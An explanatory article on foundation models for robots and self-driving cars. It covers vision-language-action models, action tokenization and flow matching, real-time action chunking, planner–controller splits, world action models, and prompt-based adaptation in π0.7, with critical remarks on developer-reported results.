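# Foundation models for robots and driving: adaptation, transfer and safety

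## What is a foundation model for robots and vehicles?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones produce text, but since about 2022 researchers have also built versions that produce movement. These models take in camera images and an instruction, and output commands for a robot's arms or a path for a car. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 438 articles, attributes their appeal to reuse, since developers can adapt one base model to each new application instead of collecting a huge dataset and training a new model from scratch.

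This hope depends on whether what a model learns from one machine, or from the web, carries over to the next machine. How far it does has to be tested. Sharing a model affects safety as well as cost, since machines that share a model can also share its faults.

### A cup and a sink

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put a cup in the sink. The robot has two arms, some cameras and a sensor in each joint that measures its angle. Many times a second, a function called the policy turns the latest images, the joint angles and the instruction into the next movement. In notation, a = π(o, ℓ), where π is the policy, o is what the machine senses at that moment, ℓ is the instruction and a is the next action, such as turning the shoulder two degrees or closing the fingers slightly. A policy can be a page of code or a network with billions of parameters.

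Developers usually train a policy on demonstrations. An operator steers the arms by remote control to put the cup in the sink, then repeats the task with the cup somewhere else, while a computer records each image with the command the operator gave at that instant. Training adjusts the network's parameters until π(o, ℓ) comes close to the recorded commands. Developers don't write rules for recognizing or gripping a cup. However, the recordings cover only the situations the operator encountered, so a network trained on white mugs may mishandle a wine glass.

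A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It has the opposite strengths. Its web training data contain far more cups than any operator will ever pick up, so it can easily find one in a photograph. Google's developer guide *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes an example in which the model receives a picture of a kitchen and a request to point to the dish rack, the faucet, the rice cooker and a unicorn, using coordinates from 0 to 1000. The request also tells the model to leave out anything that is not in the picture, which in this case is the unicorn. The picture and the request together form a prompt, which is everything a model receives at run time to specify the task. Similarly, a robot's prompt might consist of the instruction "Put the cup in the sink" and the camera image that goes with it.

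In Google's example, the coordinates go to separate planning software, which uses them with readings from the robot's 3D sensors to work out how the arm should move. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have extended to output the movements directly, without this step. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, introduced a VLM and a VLA. The VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER, has extra training in what the team calls embodied reasoning, roughly the ability to work out where things are, how they move and where to grasp them. The VLA, also called Gemini Robotics, was made by adding recordings of robot actions to the training.

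A robot can use the VLM and the VLA together. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu describe a later version of the VLM as a planner that talks with people, breaks a long chore into steps and leaves motor control to whichever VLA the robot has. If asked to clear the table, the planner would send the VLA a series of instructions, such as "put the cup in the sink."

An embodiment is the particular body a model controls, with its joints, sensors, grippers or wheels. Different embodiments need different commands for the same task, such as grasping a cup. A simple gripper has two fingers that open and close, while the hand on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The string of numbers that closes the gripper around a cup would not work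 on that hand. A car is also an embodiment, and its actions are steering, accelerating and braking.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a narrower purpose. If the kitchen robot now has to load a dishwasher, its developers record demonstrations of that task and continue training from the existing parameters. This changes the parameters, whereas a prompt does not. *Gemini Robotics* reports that a new short task can take as few as 100 demonstrations. Parada reports that adapting the small model Google DeepMind released in July 2026 to a new two-armed body takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. These figures come from the developer and exclude the expensive training that came before fine-tuning.

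### One program per job, or one model for many

The older way to move the cup is to program the robot to do it. In classical control, as Psiris and colleagues describe it, engineers first write a mathematical model that predicts how the machine will behave, then design a controller that makes it do one specific thing. This works very well where the surroundings don't change, such as a car plant where the door arrives at the same spot every time. But if somebody moves the cup in a kitchen, an engineer has to reprogram the robot.

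For years, researchers building learned robot policies normally trained a separate network for each robot and task. A laboratory would train one network to pick up cups, then start again with new data to train another to open drawers, and neither network benefited from what the other had learned.

Most working robots have not reached even that stage. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and describes most deployed robots as single-purpose machines that do repetitive work such as spray-painting cars.

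Engineers of driverless cars have traditionally split the job by function. A perception module finds and tracks other road users, a prediction module estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds, and a planning module picks a path that avoids them. The advantage of this modular design is that engineers can test each part alone. After a crash, they can find out whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected her but predicted her path wrongly. The drawback is that each module passes on only the information its interface was designed to carry. If the perception module outputs only a box labeled "pedestrian", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian was looking at her phone.

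An end-to-end design uses a single network, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. This can avoid losing useful information between separate stages, but it also leaves engineers no natural intermediate step to inspect. Some designs add intermediate outputs so that engineers can check part of the process.

"End-to-end" and "foundation model" mean different things, though people often confuse them. A small network trained from scratch to steer one model of car is end-to-end but is not a foundation model. Foundation models can also be part of a modular system. Psiris and colleagues describe a first phase of research, from 2018 to 2021, in which roboticists used ready-made language and vision models to recognise objects or interpret requests, while a hand-engineered pipeline still determined how the robot moved. Google's pairing of a planner with a VLA falls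 somewhere in the middle.

### The data that nobody has

Language models were possible largely because people had already put an enormous amount of text online for other reasons. Nothing comparable exists for robot movement. Psiris and colleagues point out that the web collections behind the early language and vision models contain no robot actions, streams of sensor readings or physical interaction. A photograph of a cup in a sink doesn't record how far anyone's fingers closed or how hard they pressed. Video is better because it shows the motion, but it shows a human hand and doesn't include motor commands.

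So developers have had to collect much of the data themselves, on real robots in real time. Google's RT-1 project, an early landmark, needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect roughly 130,000 demonstrations. Driving data is easier to collect because people already drive a great deal, and any car with the right equipment can record what its driver does alongside what its cameras capture. But companies tend to keep their logs to themselves, and the moments just before a collision, which matter most, are rare in those logs.

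If no single robot will ever have enough recordings of its own, its developers also need to use recordings from other robots. When data recorded on one machine improves performance on another, this is called cross-embodiment transfer. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini Robotics mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research platform, and then demonstrated it on a pair of Franka arms, which many academic laboratories use, and, after specialisation, on the humanoid Apollo. These demonstrations show that the model can run on other bodies, but measuring how much the ALOHA recordings helped requires a comparison with a model trained without them. Adding data from another source sometimes makes performance worse, which researchers call negative transfer. If transfer turned out to be weak in general, every machine would need its own large dataset, and there would be much less reason to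 build a shared model.

### From RT-1 to Gemini Robotics

RT-1 (Robotics Transformer 1) appeared in December 2022. Google trained this single network on the demonstrations just mentioned, and it could follow more than 700 instructions, most of them about handling objects in office kitchens. Its successor, RT-2, appeared in July 2023. Google DeepMind started with a VLM already trained on web data and trained it to output movements in the same form as text. The term "vision-language-action model" dates from RT-2.

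In October 2023, Google DeepMind and a large group of academic laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot, to ease the shortage of data. In October 2024, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented EMMA, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted to plan a car's path from camera images. The first Gemini Robotics report came out in March 2025.

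Psiris and colleagues date the current phase of robotics research from 2024 and name it after real-world deployment and the use of many senses at once. Deployment is still more limited for robots than for cars.

### Who builds them, and what is in use in late 2026

Google DeepMind offers its robot models on very different terms. Anyone can use Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that decides the cup should go in the sink, through Google AI Studio, the company's public site for developers. Parada says only early-access partners can use the two action models of the same generation, which would carry out the move. The smaller one is built on the company's compact Gemma models, and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), limits it to a select group of trusted testers. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a stronger VLA on 10 November, again for Google's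 robotics partners.

Several companies besides Google develop these models. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, and the chipmaker Nvidia have both put robot models online to download and fine-tune. Figure, in California, builds a humanoid robot and Helix, the model that controls it. Wayve, in London, develops end-to-end models for driving.

Humanoid robots in factories are at the pilot stage. Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 on car production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, where it picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Google reports a 96% success rate, but 宋 (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that this was a proof of concept and that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. A 96% success rate over 25 attempts would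 be much weaker evidence than the same rate over 2,500. BMW is also expanding its own humanoid tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

*Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027. GlobalFoundries already uses Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and two Spots have completed more than 90,000 inspections in Singapore since April with a 99% mission success rate. That record alone does not show that foundation models were responsible, because GlobalFoundries has run Spot at its Vermont plant for more than four years, longer than VLAs have existed.

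Homes are harder for robots. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that were new to the robots, on chores such as folding towels and making beds, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the company's own figures, in which the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that Figure trained without its recordings of human behaviour. That is a large improvement, but still too unreliable for a household appliance. Humanoid shipments are nevertheless climbing steeply, with Rachman and colleagues citing a rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026, though shipped robots may well go to laboratories or pilots.

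Waymo already carries the public in driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), which names Zoox and Tesla as its main rivals. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in early 2026, according to company figures reported in UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that Waymo took its cars off all US freeways in November after several traffic incidents, but continued freeway testing with trained specialists. Waymo's taxi rides don't test EMMA, which the company presented as research and which uses only cameras. The taxis also use lidar and radar, and their record reflects the performance of the whole system.

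## How does a model trained on pictures and text produce movement?

A vision-language model (VLM) outputs text one token at a time, where a token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network gives every entry a probability, and software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. A robot arm needs a target angle for each joint many times a second, and the angles must be precise enough that the arm doesn't crush a cup. Developers can represent movements as tokens, so that the VLM outputs them like any other text, or they can attach a second, smaller network that outputs the numbers directly. Recent models from Physical Intelligence use both methods.

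### Movements as tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest form of the first route. It represents each action as eight numbers: three for how far to move the gripper in each direction, three for how far to rotate it about each axis, one for how far to open it, and one for whether the task is finished. It divides the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token. If the gripper can move at most 10 cm either way in one step, each movement bin is about 0.8 mm wide, and "3 cm to the left" becomes bin 89.

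Training then looks like ordinary question answering. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to complete the task, and the right answer is the string of numbers from the recording. On the robot, software restricts the model to valid action tokens and turns its answer back into movement. The team also kept web images and text in the training data, because the model handled new situations better when trained on both than when trained on robot data alone.

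This approach needs no new network parts, but it is slow. The largest RT-2 model had 55 billion parameters and ran in the cloud at one to three actions a second, while a 5-billion-parameter version produced about five a second. That is fast enough to pick up a can, but folding a shirt requires quicker adjustments.

One remedy is to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, in a single step. With binning, however, a chunk can require many tokens. Two arms controlled by 14 numbers, at 50 commands a second, need 700 tokens for one second of movement. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found in *FAST* that binning also impairs training. At 50 commands a second, a joint barely moves between commands, so a network can score well by copying the previous token and learn little about where the arm should go.

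A toy problem showed this. A small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. Binning worked well with 25 samples along the curve. As the number of samples rose toward 800, the error climbed steeply until the network only repeated its first value, although the curves were no harder. On real robots, policies trained with binned actions made no progress at clearing a table at 20 Hz or folding T-shirts at 50 Hz.

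The FAST paper's method, also called FAST, compresses the movement before training. It first rescales each joint's values to the same range. Then it applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to rewrite a second of motion as a sum of slow and fast waves, with a number for the size of each wave. A smooth reach can be described with only a few slow waves, so most of the numbers round to zero. Byte-pair encoding, a technique from language models, then replaces each common run of numbers with a single token. The slow waves come first in the sequence, so the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before the details.

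For one second of shirt folding, this compression cut 700 tokens to 53. On a dataset recorded at 5 Hz, which had less repetition to remove, it cut only 35 to 20. The rounding loses some detail, and the model still has to output its tokens one after another, each requiring a pass through a language model with 2 billion parameters. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to produce one second of movement. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several newer schemes that learn the compression from data, and proposes one intended to preserve the physical ordering of movements in the tokens.

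### From noise to a movement

A network that outputs all the joint angles at once and is penalized for any difference from the recording can fail because demonstrations disagree. If half the operators carried the cup to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the path with the smallest average error goes down the middle, into the bottle, so the policy has to be able to choose one side.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, dealt with this through flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. They attached a smaller network, the action expert, to a VLM and trained it to turn random noise into a movement. Each training example starts with a recorded chunk, A, and a set of random numbers of the same shape, ε. Mixing the two gives

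A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The training objective is

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(A_τ, o, ℓ, τ) − (A − ε) ‖²

Here v_θ is the network and θ its parameters. It takes the noisy chunk, what the robot senses (o), the instruction (ℓ) and the value of τ, and it outputs a direction, meaning how much to change each number in the chunk. A − ε is the correct direction, straight from the noise to the recording. The double bars and the square add up the errors over the whole chunk, and E averages them over many recordings, draws of noise and values of τ. Training adjusts θ to make L small. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but the rule they give for producing movements only works with the sign the other way round.)

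To produce a movement, the robot's software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the network's output:

A_(τ+δ) = A_τ + δ · v_θ(A_τ, o, ℓ, τ)

π0 uses ten steps, so δ = 0.1. If a joint's recorded value is 2 degrees and its noise value is −1, the correct direction is 3, and ten steps of 0.3 lead from −1 to 2. On a real task there is no recording, so the network estimates the direction, and the estimate changes as the chunk takes shape. In the example of the cup and the bottle, some starting noise leads to the left-hand route and some to the right-hand one, and a well-trained network rarely ends in the middle.

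Refining actions this way is much faster than outputting them as tokens. The VLM processes the images and instruction once, the software stores the result, and only the action expert has to run ten times. In π0, the expert has 300 million parameters, compared with the VLM's 3 billion, and it refines all 50 actions of a chunk together. Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 took about 100 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, while the token version took 750 milliseconds on the same kind of graphics card.

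However, the token version matched π0's performance with a fifth of the computing time for training, and followed instructions more closely in one set of tests. Researchers are also still trying to reduce the computing time needed for the repeated passes through the expert. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the starting noise with the actions the robot has just executed, which are presumably closer to what it should do next.

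### From camera to motor in π0.7

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model that combines the two approaches. Its backbone, which processes images and language, is a 4-billion-parameter VLM from Google's Gemma 3 family. The action expert has 860 million parameters, and the whole model has about 5 billion.

When someone tells the robot to put the cup in the sink, the backbone receives images from up to four cameras, each with up to six frames of recent history, along with the joint angles and a prompt that includes the instruction. The action expert uses the backbone's internal activations to refine noise into a chunk of 50 actions in five steps. Each action is a set of target positions. A simple feedback controller, of a kind used long before foundation models, then drives each joint toward its target.

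At 50 Hz, a chunk of 50 actions covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 actions (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. So in "50 Hz control", the motors get 50 new targets a second, but the model processes new images and generates a new chunk only two or three times a second. On a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which run at 20 Hz, the same 50 actions cover 2.5 seconds.

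### Why the action expert must not retrain the backbone

Neural networks learn by passing error signals, called gradients, backward from the output through every layer that produced it. In π0, gradients from the action expert also flowed into the VLM. This was a problem because the expert starts with random parameters, so its early gradients adjust the VLM to suit a component whose outputs are still meaningless.

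Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this slowed training and damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. In their example, someone tells π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and the robot picks up a piece of trash instead. They presume that interference from the gradients is the cause.

The VLM backbone needs to learn from robot data because training on web images never required it to represent the details that a gripper depends on. In one experiment, freezing the VLM and training only the action expert gave a success rate of 0%.

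Physical Intelligence's solution is to train the backbone to predict FAST tokens alongside ordinary image and text tasks. The action expert learns by flow matching at the same time and reads from the backbone, but its gradients do not flow back into the backbone. The backbone therefore learns about movement through tokens, a format it already handles well. On the robot, only the expert produces actions, which avoids the delay of generating FAST tokens. π0.7 uses this method. The evidence for the method comes from the company's tests of its own models.

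### Acting on an old picture

A chatbot can pause before it answers, but a robot may have to respond while things around it are moving, such as a cup that has started to tip. If the robot finishes one chunk of actions and stops until the next is ready, its arm visibly hesitates. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that these pauses also make the robot's movements differ from the demonstrations. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use.

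Starting the calculation early removes the pause, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over a box while the new one, based on a slightly later image, takes it under. Switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths may drive it into the box. Replanning less often reduces the number of switches but makes the robot slower to respond.

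Real-time chunking treats the problem like filling in a missing part of a photograph. If a calculation takes 100 milliseconds and a command goes out every 20, the robot will execute five more actions from the old chunk before the new one arrives. The software fixes those five as the start of the new chunk, and the model generates the rest to fit them. This works on existing flow-matching models without retraining. In one test, a robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds. However, the method adds calculation to every refinement step, which makes the delay longer.

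*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved this work into training, so that the network learns to continue a movement already under way. For each training example, the researchers pick a random delay in steps, give the network that many recorded actions without noise, and score it only on the rest of the chunk. On a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the average delay was 108 milliseconds instead of 135, with similar success and speed. In simulation, the new version did better at delays of two steps or more and slightly worse at shorter delays.

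Its weakness is that developers must guess in advance which delays the robot will encounter. It also treats actions as either fixed or completely free. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) soften that boundary in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*. In simulation, they report about 10% less jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) at long delays.

π0.7 trains with simulated delays of 0 to 12 steps, or up to 240 milliseconds at 50 Hz. Ai and colleagues measured 38 milliseconds for its simplest configuration on one Nvidia H100, a data-center processor, and 127 in the worst case, with image history and pictures of the next goal in the prompt. That leaves some room for a slow network. A delay beyond 240 milliseconds would put the model in a situation it never met in training.

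Even so, during the delay the robot carries out movements planned from an old picture. A delay of 240 milliseconds is usually acceptable for an arm moving slowly over a sink, but a car at 30 meters a second (108 km/h) covers 7.2 meters in that time. The delay is also only part of the reaction time. If somebody reaches for the cup just after the cameras have captured the images for one chunk, the next images may come 25 actions, or half a second, later. With the worst-case calculation time added, the arm could take more than 0.6 seconds to respond.

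### A slow planner and a fast controller

Clearing a table takes minutes, and deciding what to do first may take a larger model than one that has to replan several times a second. Google divides the work this way between a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls the arm. Hansen and Xu explain that developers register the VLA with the planner as a tool, a function it can call. The robot's navigation software can be another tool. Once the VLA has started on a cup, the planner monitors the live video and decides when to call the VLA again for the next dish. The planner works out the next step while the arm is still moving, so the robot doesn't need to stop between steps.

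To do this, the planner has to recognize when a step is finished, which is difficult. In Google's own tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, where random guessing would get 20%. When it had to find the exact moment of a critical event, it was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. One example Google gives is the moment to stop pouring coffee. A one-second error hardly matters for moving on to the next dish, but it could easily overfill a cup, so the VLA has to make such fast corrections.

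*Gemini Robotics* reports that the first Gemini Robotics VLA was split for speed into a backbone that ran in the cloud and a small decoder that ran on the robot's computer. Google trained a smaller version of its embodied-reasoning model for the backbone and cut the response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole path from camera image to action chunk took about 250 milliseconds, but each chunk held many actions, so the robot could still receive commands at 50 Hz.

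If the model runs in the cloud, a robot can use one too large to carry, and one service can control several robots, as RT-2's did. But the robot then depends on a network connection. In their paper on real-time chunking, Black and colleagues cite a network delay of 13 milliseconds for π0 over a cable in perfect conditions, and expect it could easily exceed 20 milliseconds in realistic ones. Those delays are manageable, but a lost connection is more serious because the robot soon reaches the end of its last chunk of actions.

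On-device models avoid this but have to be smaller. According to Google DeepMind's model card, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is competitive with the larger VLA on tasks like those in its training, but is limited in generalizing to unfamiliar tasks and controlling robots with many joints. The first limitation matters because coping with unfamiliar tasks is much of the reason for using a foundation model. Local models can also be slow. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds on a data-center processor even after researchers had optimized it for speed.

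### Starting from a model that predicts video

Training on images and captions helps a VLM find a cup but teaches it little about what happens when a gripper pushes one. Some developers therefore start from a world model, which predicts or generates what a scene will look like next, given actions or a description. A world action model is a video-predicting model that has also been trained to output actions. The argument for it is that a network can't predict a convincing video of an arm lifting a cup without representing how both of them move, and that producing the motor commands should then be relatively easy. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as using the causal link between a robot's actions and what happens next.

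Generating video is slow, however. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a single network that turns noise into video and actions together, so that the movement matches the predicted scene. Its developers had to make it 38 times faster before it could control a robot at 7 Hz. *SkelWAM* (2026) avoids most of this delay by using video prediction only during training. On the robot, its network processes the current image once, without generating future frames. *Action Images* (2026) turns the robot's movements into video, so that one video model can predict both the scene and the movements. Its developers say it is not yet a full closed-loop policy, one that keeps correcting its movement from new images.

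Nvidia has made the boldest claims so far. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced GR00T 2, an open world action model built on Nvidia's Cosmos family of world models, on 9 November. Its training data include 100,000 hours of video filmed from people's point of view. Nvidia reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of them. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

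Succeeding "at least once" is a low bar, because a robot that succeeds on one try in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The result with five demonstrations is much more impressive when compared with the "as few as 100" demonstrations that Google reported for new short tasks with the first Gemini Robotics VLA, although the tasks were different and both figures come from the developers.

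Even if the figures hold up, they don't show that predicting video caused the improvement. Showing that would require comparing two models of the same size, trained on the same recordings, only one of which learned to predict video. GR00T 2 also learned from an enormous collection of human video. Docca reports that it ranks among the top three on four benchmarks that include both VLAs and world action models, but such rankings compare finished systems, which can differ in data and size as well as design.

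## How can a prompt adapt one model to many tasks?

A robot that clears tables may next have to load an air fryer. Its developers can fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the new task, or they can change the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires far fewer resources. However, prompts have been a weak way to adapt robots because most VLAs learn from recordings that carry only a short instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen". These instructions leave out how fast to move, which hand to use and how to grip things, so the model learns these details from whatever habits the recordings contain.

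### The π0.7 prompt

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, takes a much longer prompt. In an example from Ai and colleagues, the prompt gives the task (peel vegetables), the subtask (pick up the peeler), a speed of 8000, a quality of 5, "false" for mistakes and "joint" for the control mode. The prompt can also include subgoal images, which show what the cameras should capture a moment later.

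| Part of the prompt | What it holds during training | Where it comes from on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole job | The user |
| Subtask | A description of the current step | A person, or a second model that picks the next step |
| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views of the near future | A world model |
| Speed | The length of the recording, to the nearest 500 time steps | A fast value for that task |
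| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in this part of the recording | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Joint angles or gripper positions | The developers' choice |

The speed number is a length in steps, so a lower number means a faster robot. At 50 steps a second, 8000 steps take 2 minutes and 40 seconds. On the robot, the developers set the length so that only 15% of the recordings of that task were shorter.

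The subgoal images show details that the text instructions omit. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but an image of the gripper closed around it does. Physical Intelligence built the world model from BAGEL, an image generator with 14 billion parameters. It takes the current camera images and the subtask, and generates images of the scene as it should look once the subtask is complete. Because BAGEL was trained on web images, it can generate images of objects and tasks that are missing from the robot recordings. π0.7 then only has to predict the movements that lead from the current images to the generated ones. In training, the real subgoal images are later frames from the same recording, and the team added many generated ones so that π0.7 would learn to handle their flaws.

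These images take more computation to produce than the rest of the prompt. Generating a new set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 processors, in addition to the one that runs π0.7. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, and its software requests new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. An image can therefore be more than five seconds out of date, and if somebody moves the cup in that time, the image shows it in the wrong place.

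### Why labelled failures are useful

Developers usually filter out bad recordings, because a policy that learns by imitation will imitate those too. The speed, quality and mistake labels offer an alternative. Let m stand for these labels, and let π(a | o, ℓ) be the probability that the policy chooses movement a, given what the robot senses (o) and the instruction (ℓ). A policy that never receives the labels learns a mixture:

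π(a | o, ℓ) = Σ_m p(m | o, ℓ) · π(a | o, ℓ, m)

Here p(m | o, ℓ) is the share of recordings in that situation that have the labels m. If the robot fumbled the cup in 30% of them, a policy that copies the recordings faithfully will fumble about 30% of the time. With the labels in the prompt, the network can learn how good and bad attempts differ, and the developers can ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The bad recordings still help because they show situations that never arise in a clean demonstration.

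This let Physical Intelligence use failed demonstrations and the robots' own runs from tests of earlier models. Some of those runs came from specialist models, each trained on a single task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 matched these specialists at making espresso and completed more boxes and difficult laundry items per hour.

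The team tested the labels most directly on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then trained eight models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it, with and without labels each time. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance when the data was labeled, but could reduce it otherwise. These results cover one task at one company, and the paper gives them only as a chart, so the size of the effect is hard to state. In another comparison, also shown only as a chart, π0.7 did better than a version without labels on laundry, espresso and box building, with the largest gap in successes per hour.

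Quality labels record how an episode turned out, which depends on luck as well as skill, and more data won't remove this limit. If most quality-5 recordings started with the shirt already flat, prompting the model for quality 5 will not make it flatten a crumpled one.

### Leaving parts out, and turning labels up

Training randomly deletes parts of π0.7's prompt, so the model can work with whichever parts are available. It removes all the speed, quality and mistake labels from 15% of examples and, separately, each label with a probability of 5%. Only a quarter of examples include subgoal images, and 30% of those lose the written subtask, because the images can replace it. The control mode is always kept, presumably because the same output numbers would mean different movements in the two modes.

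Random deletion also makes classifier-free guidance possible, a technique from image generation that strengthens a label. At each step that refines noise into movement, the software compares the network's output with and without the label and exaggerates the difference:

∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) + β [ ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C) − ∇ₐ log π(a | o, C⁻) ]

C is the full prompt, C⁻ is the prompt without the label, and β sets the strength. The term ∇ₐ log π is the direction in which to change the movement a to make it more probable. The same rule works for the directions that π0.7's action expert outputs. If the expert would change a joint angle by 3 degrees with the label and 2 degrees without it, β = 1.3 gives a change of 3 + 1.3 × (3 − 2) = 4.3 degrees.

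By Bayes' rule, this roughly amounts to choosing movements with a probability proportional to

π(a | o, C) · p(m | a, o, C⁻)^β

The second factor is the probability that an episode with movement a would have received the labels m. Guidance therefore makes movements typical of fast, clean episodes more likely. The method is called classifier-free guidance because an older technique needed a separate classifier to estimate that probability.

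Ai and colleagues use values of β from 1.3 to 2.2, which they call moderate. A much larger value could make the arm move in ways that appear in no recording. Guidance doesn't change the network's weights, but the network has to process two versions of the prompt.

### Following words against habit

A prompt only helps if the model uses it. If the robots in the training data always do the same thing in a given scene, a policy can match the recordings perfectly without using the instruction. Ai and colleagues therefore built two tests in which the usual action for the scene is wrong.

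In the training data, robots clearing a table put dishes in a bin for washing and rubbish in the trash. The first test reverses this, so the robot has to put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of rubbish in the dish bin. The second test is to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only show food moving from fridge to microwave. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models on both tests, but it needed the subgoal images to succeed on the microwave task. The world model can generate a picture of the food in the fridge from the instruction alone, which gives π0.7 a target that its own recordings don't contain.

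The results of these tests, too, are available only as charts of task progress, with a point for each object or step. The tests are still better evidence of instruction following than an ordinary success rate, because a robot can't pass them by repeating its most common behaviour.

### Coaching a robot through a new task

Simply asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer doesn't work. The job has several stages, and the robot data include no recordings of it. But a person can talk the robot through it, starting with "grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand" and then telling it to open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer.

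Coaching doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs a person on every run. To automate it, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a version of π0.7 on the coaching sessions. Given the scene, the task and the instructions so far, this version outputs the next instruction for the original π0.7 to carry out. On five tasks, including loading the air fryer and toasting a bagel, the autonomous system performed about as well as live coaching. The fine-tuning changed only the weights of the model that generates the instructions, and nobody had to steer the arms by remote control to collect new data.

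The coaching results also appear only as charts, and the scores give partial credit. Loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing it, so a robot that does everything except close the air fryer scores 75%. According to the paper's text, success rates are often above 90% on tasks from the training data, but 60–80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, such as folding shirts on arms that had no folding data. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks are really new. Air fryers and similar appliances appear in their videos of people and in data from other laboratories, so π0.7 may be recombining parts of its training data. That distinction may matter little to users, but it matters more for predicting which task will fail next.

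### Describing the robot's body

A prompt can also describe the machine. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter the network alongside the images and text. Each data source (a particular robot with its cameras and surroundings) has its own list. The numbers start random, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights. People can't read a soft prompt, but it should end up encoding what is specific to that robot.

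The team trained on 290,000 recordings from seven hardware set-ups and compared soft prompts with three alternatives: separate output layers for each robot, separate input layers, and written descriptions of the hardware. Training was most stable with soft prompts. When the team built up the model piece by piece, adding soft prompts raised the success rate on Simpler-WidowX, a simulated benchmark, from 64.6% to 73.8%. This gain was useful but smaller than those from a better way of encoding the inputs (16.7 percentage points) and a larger model (15.8).

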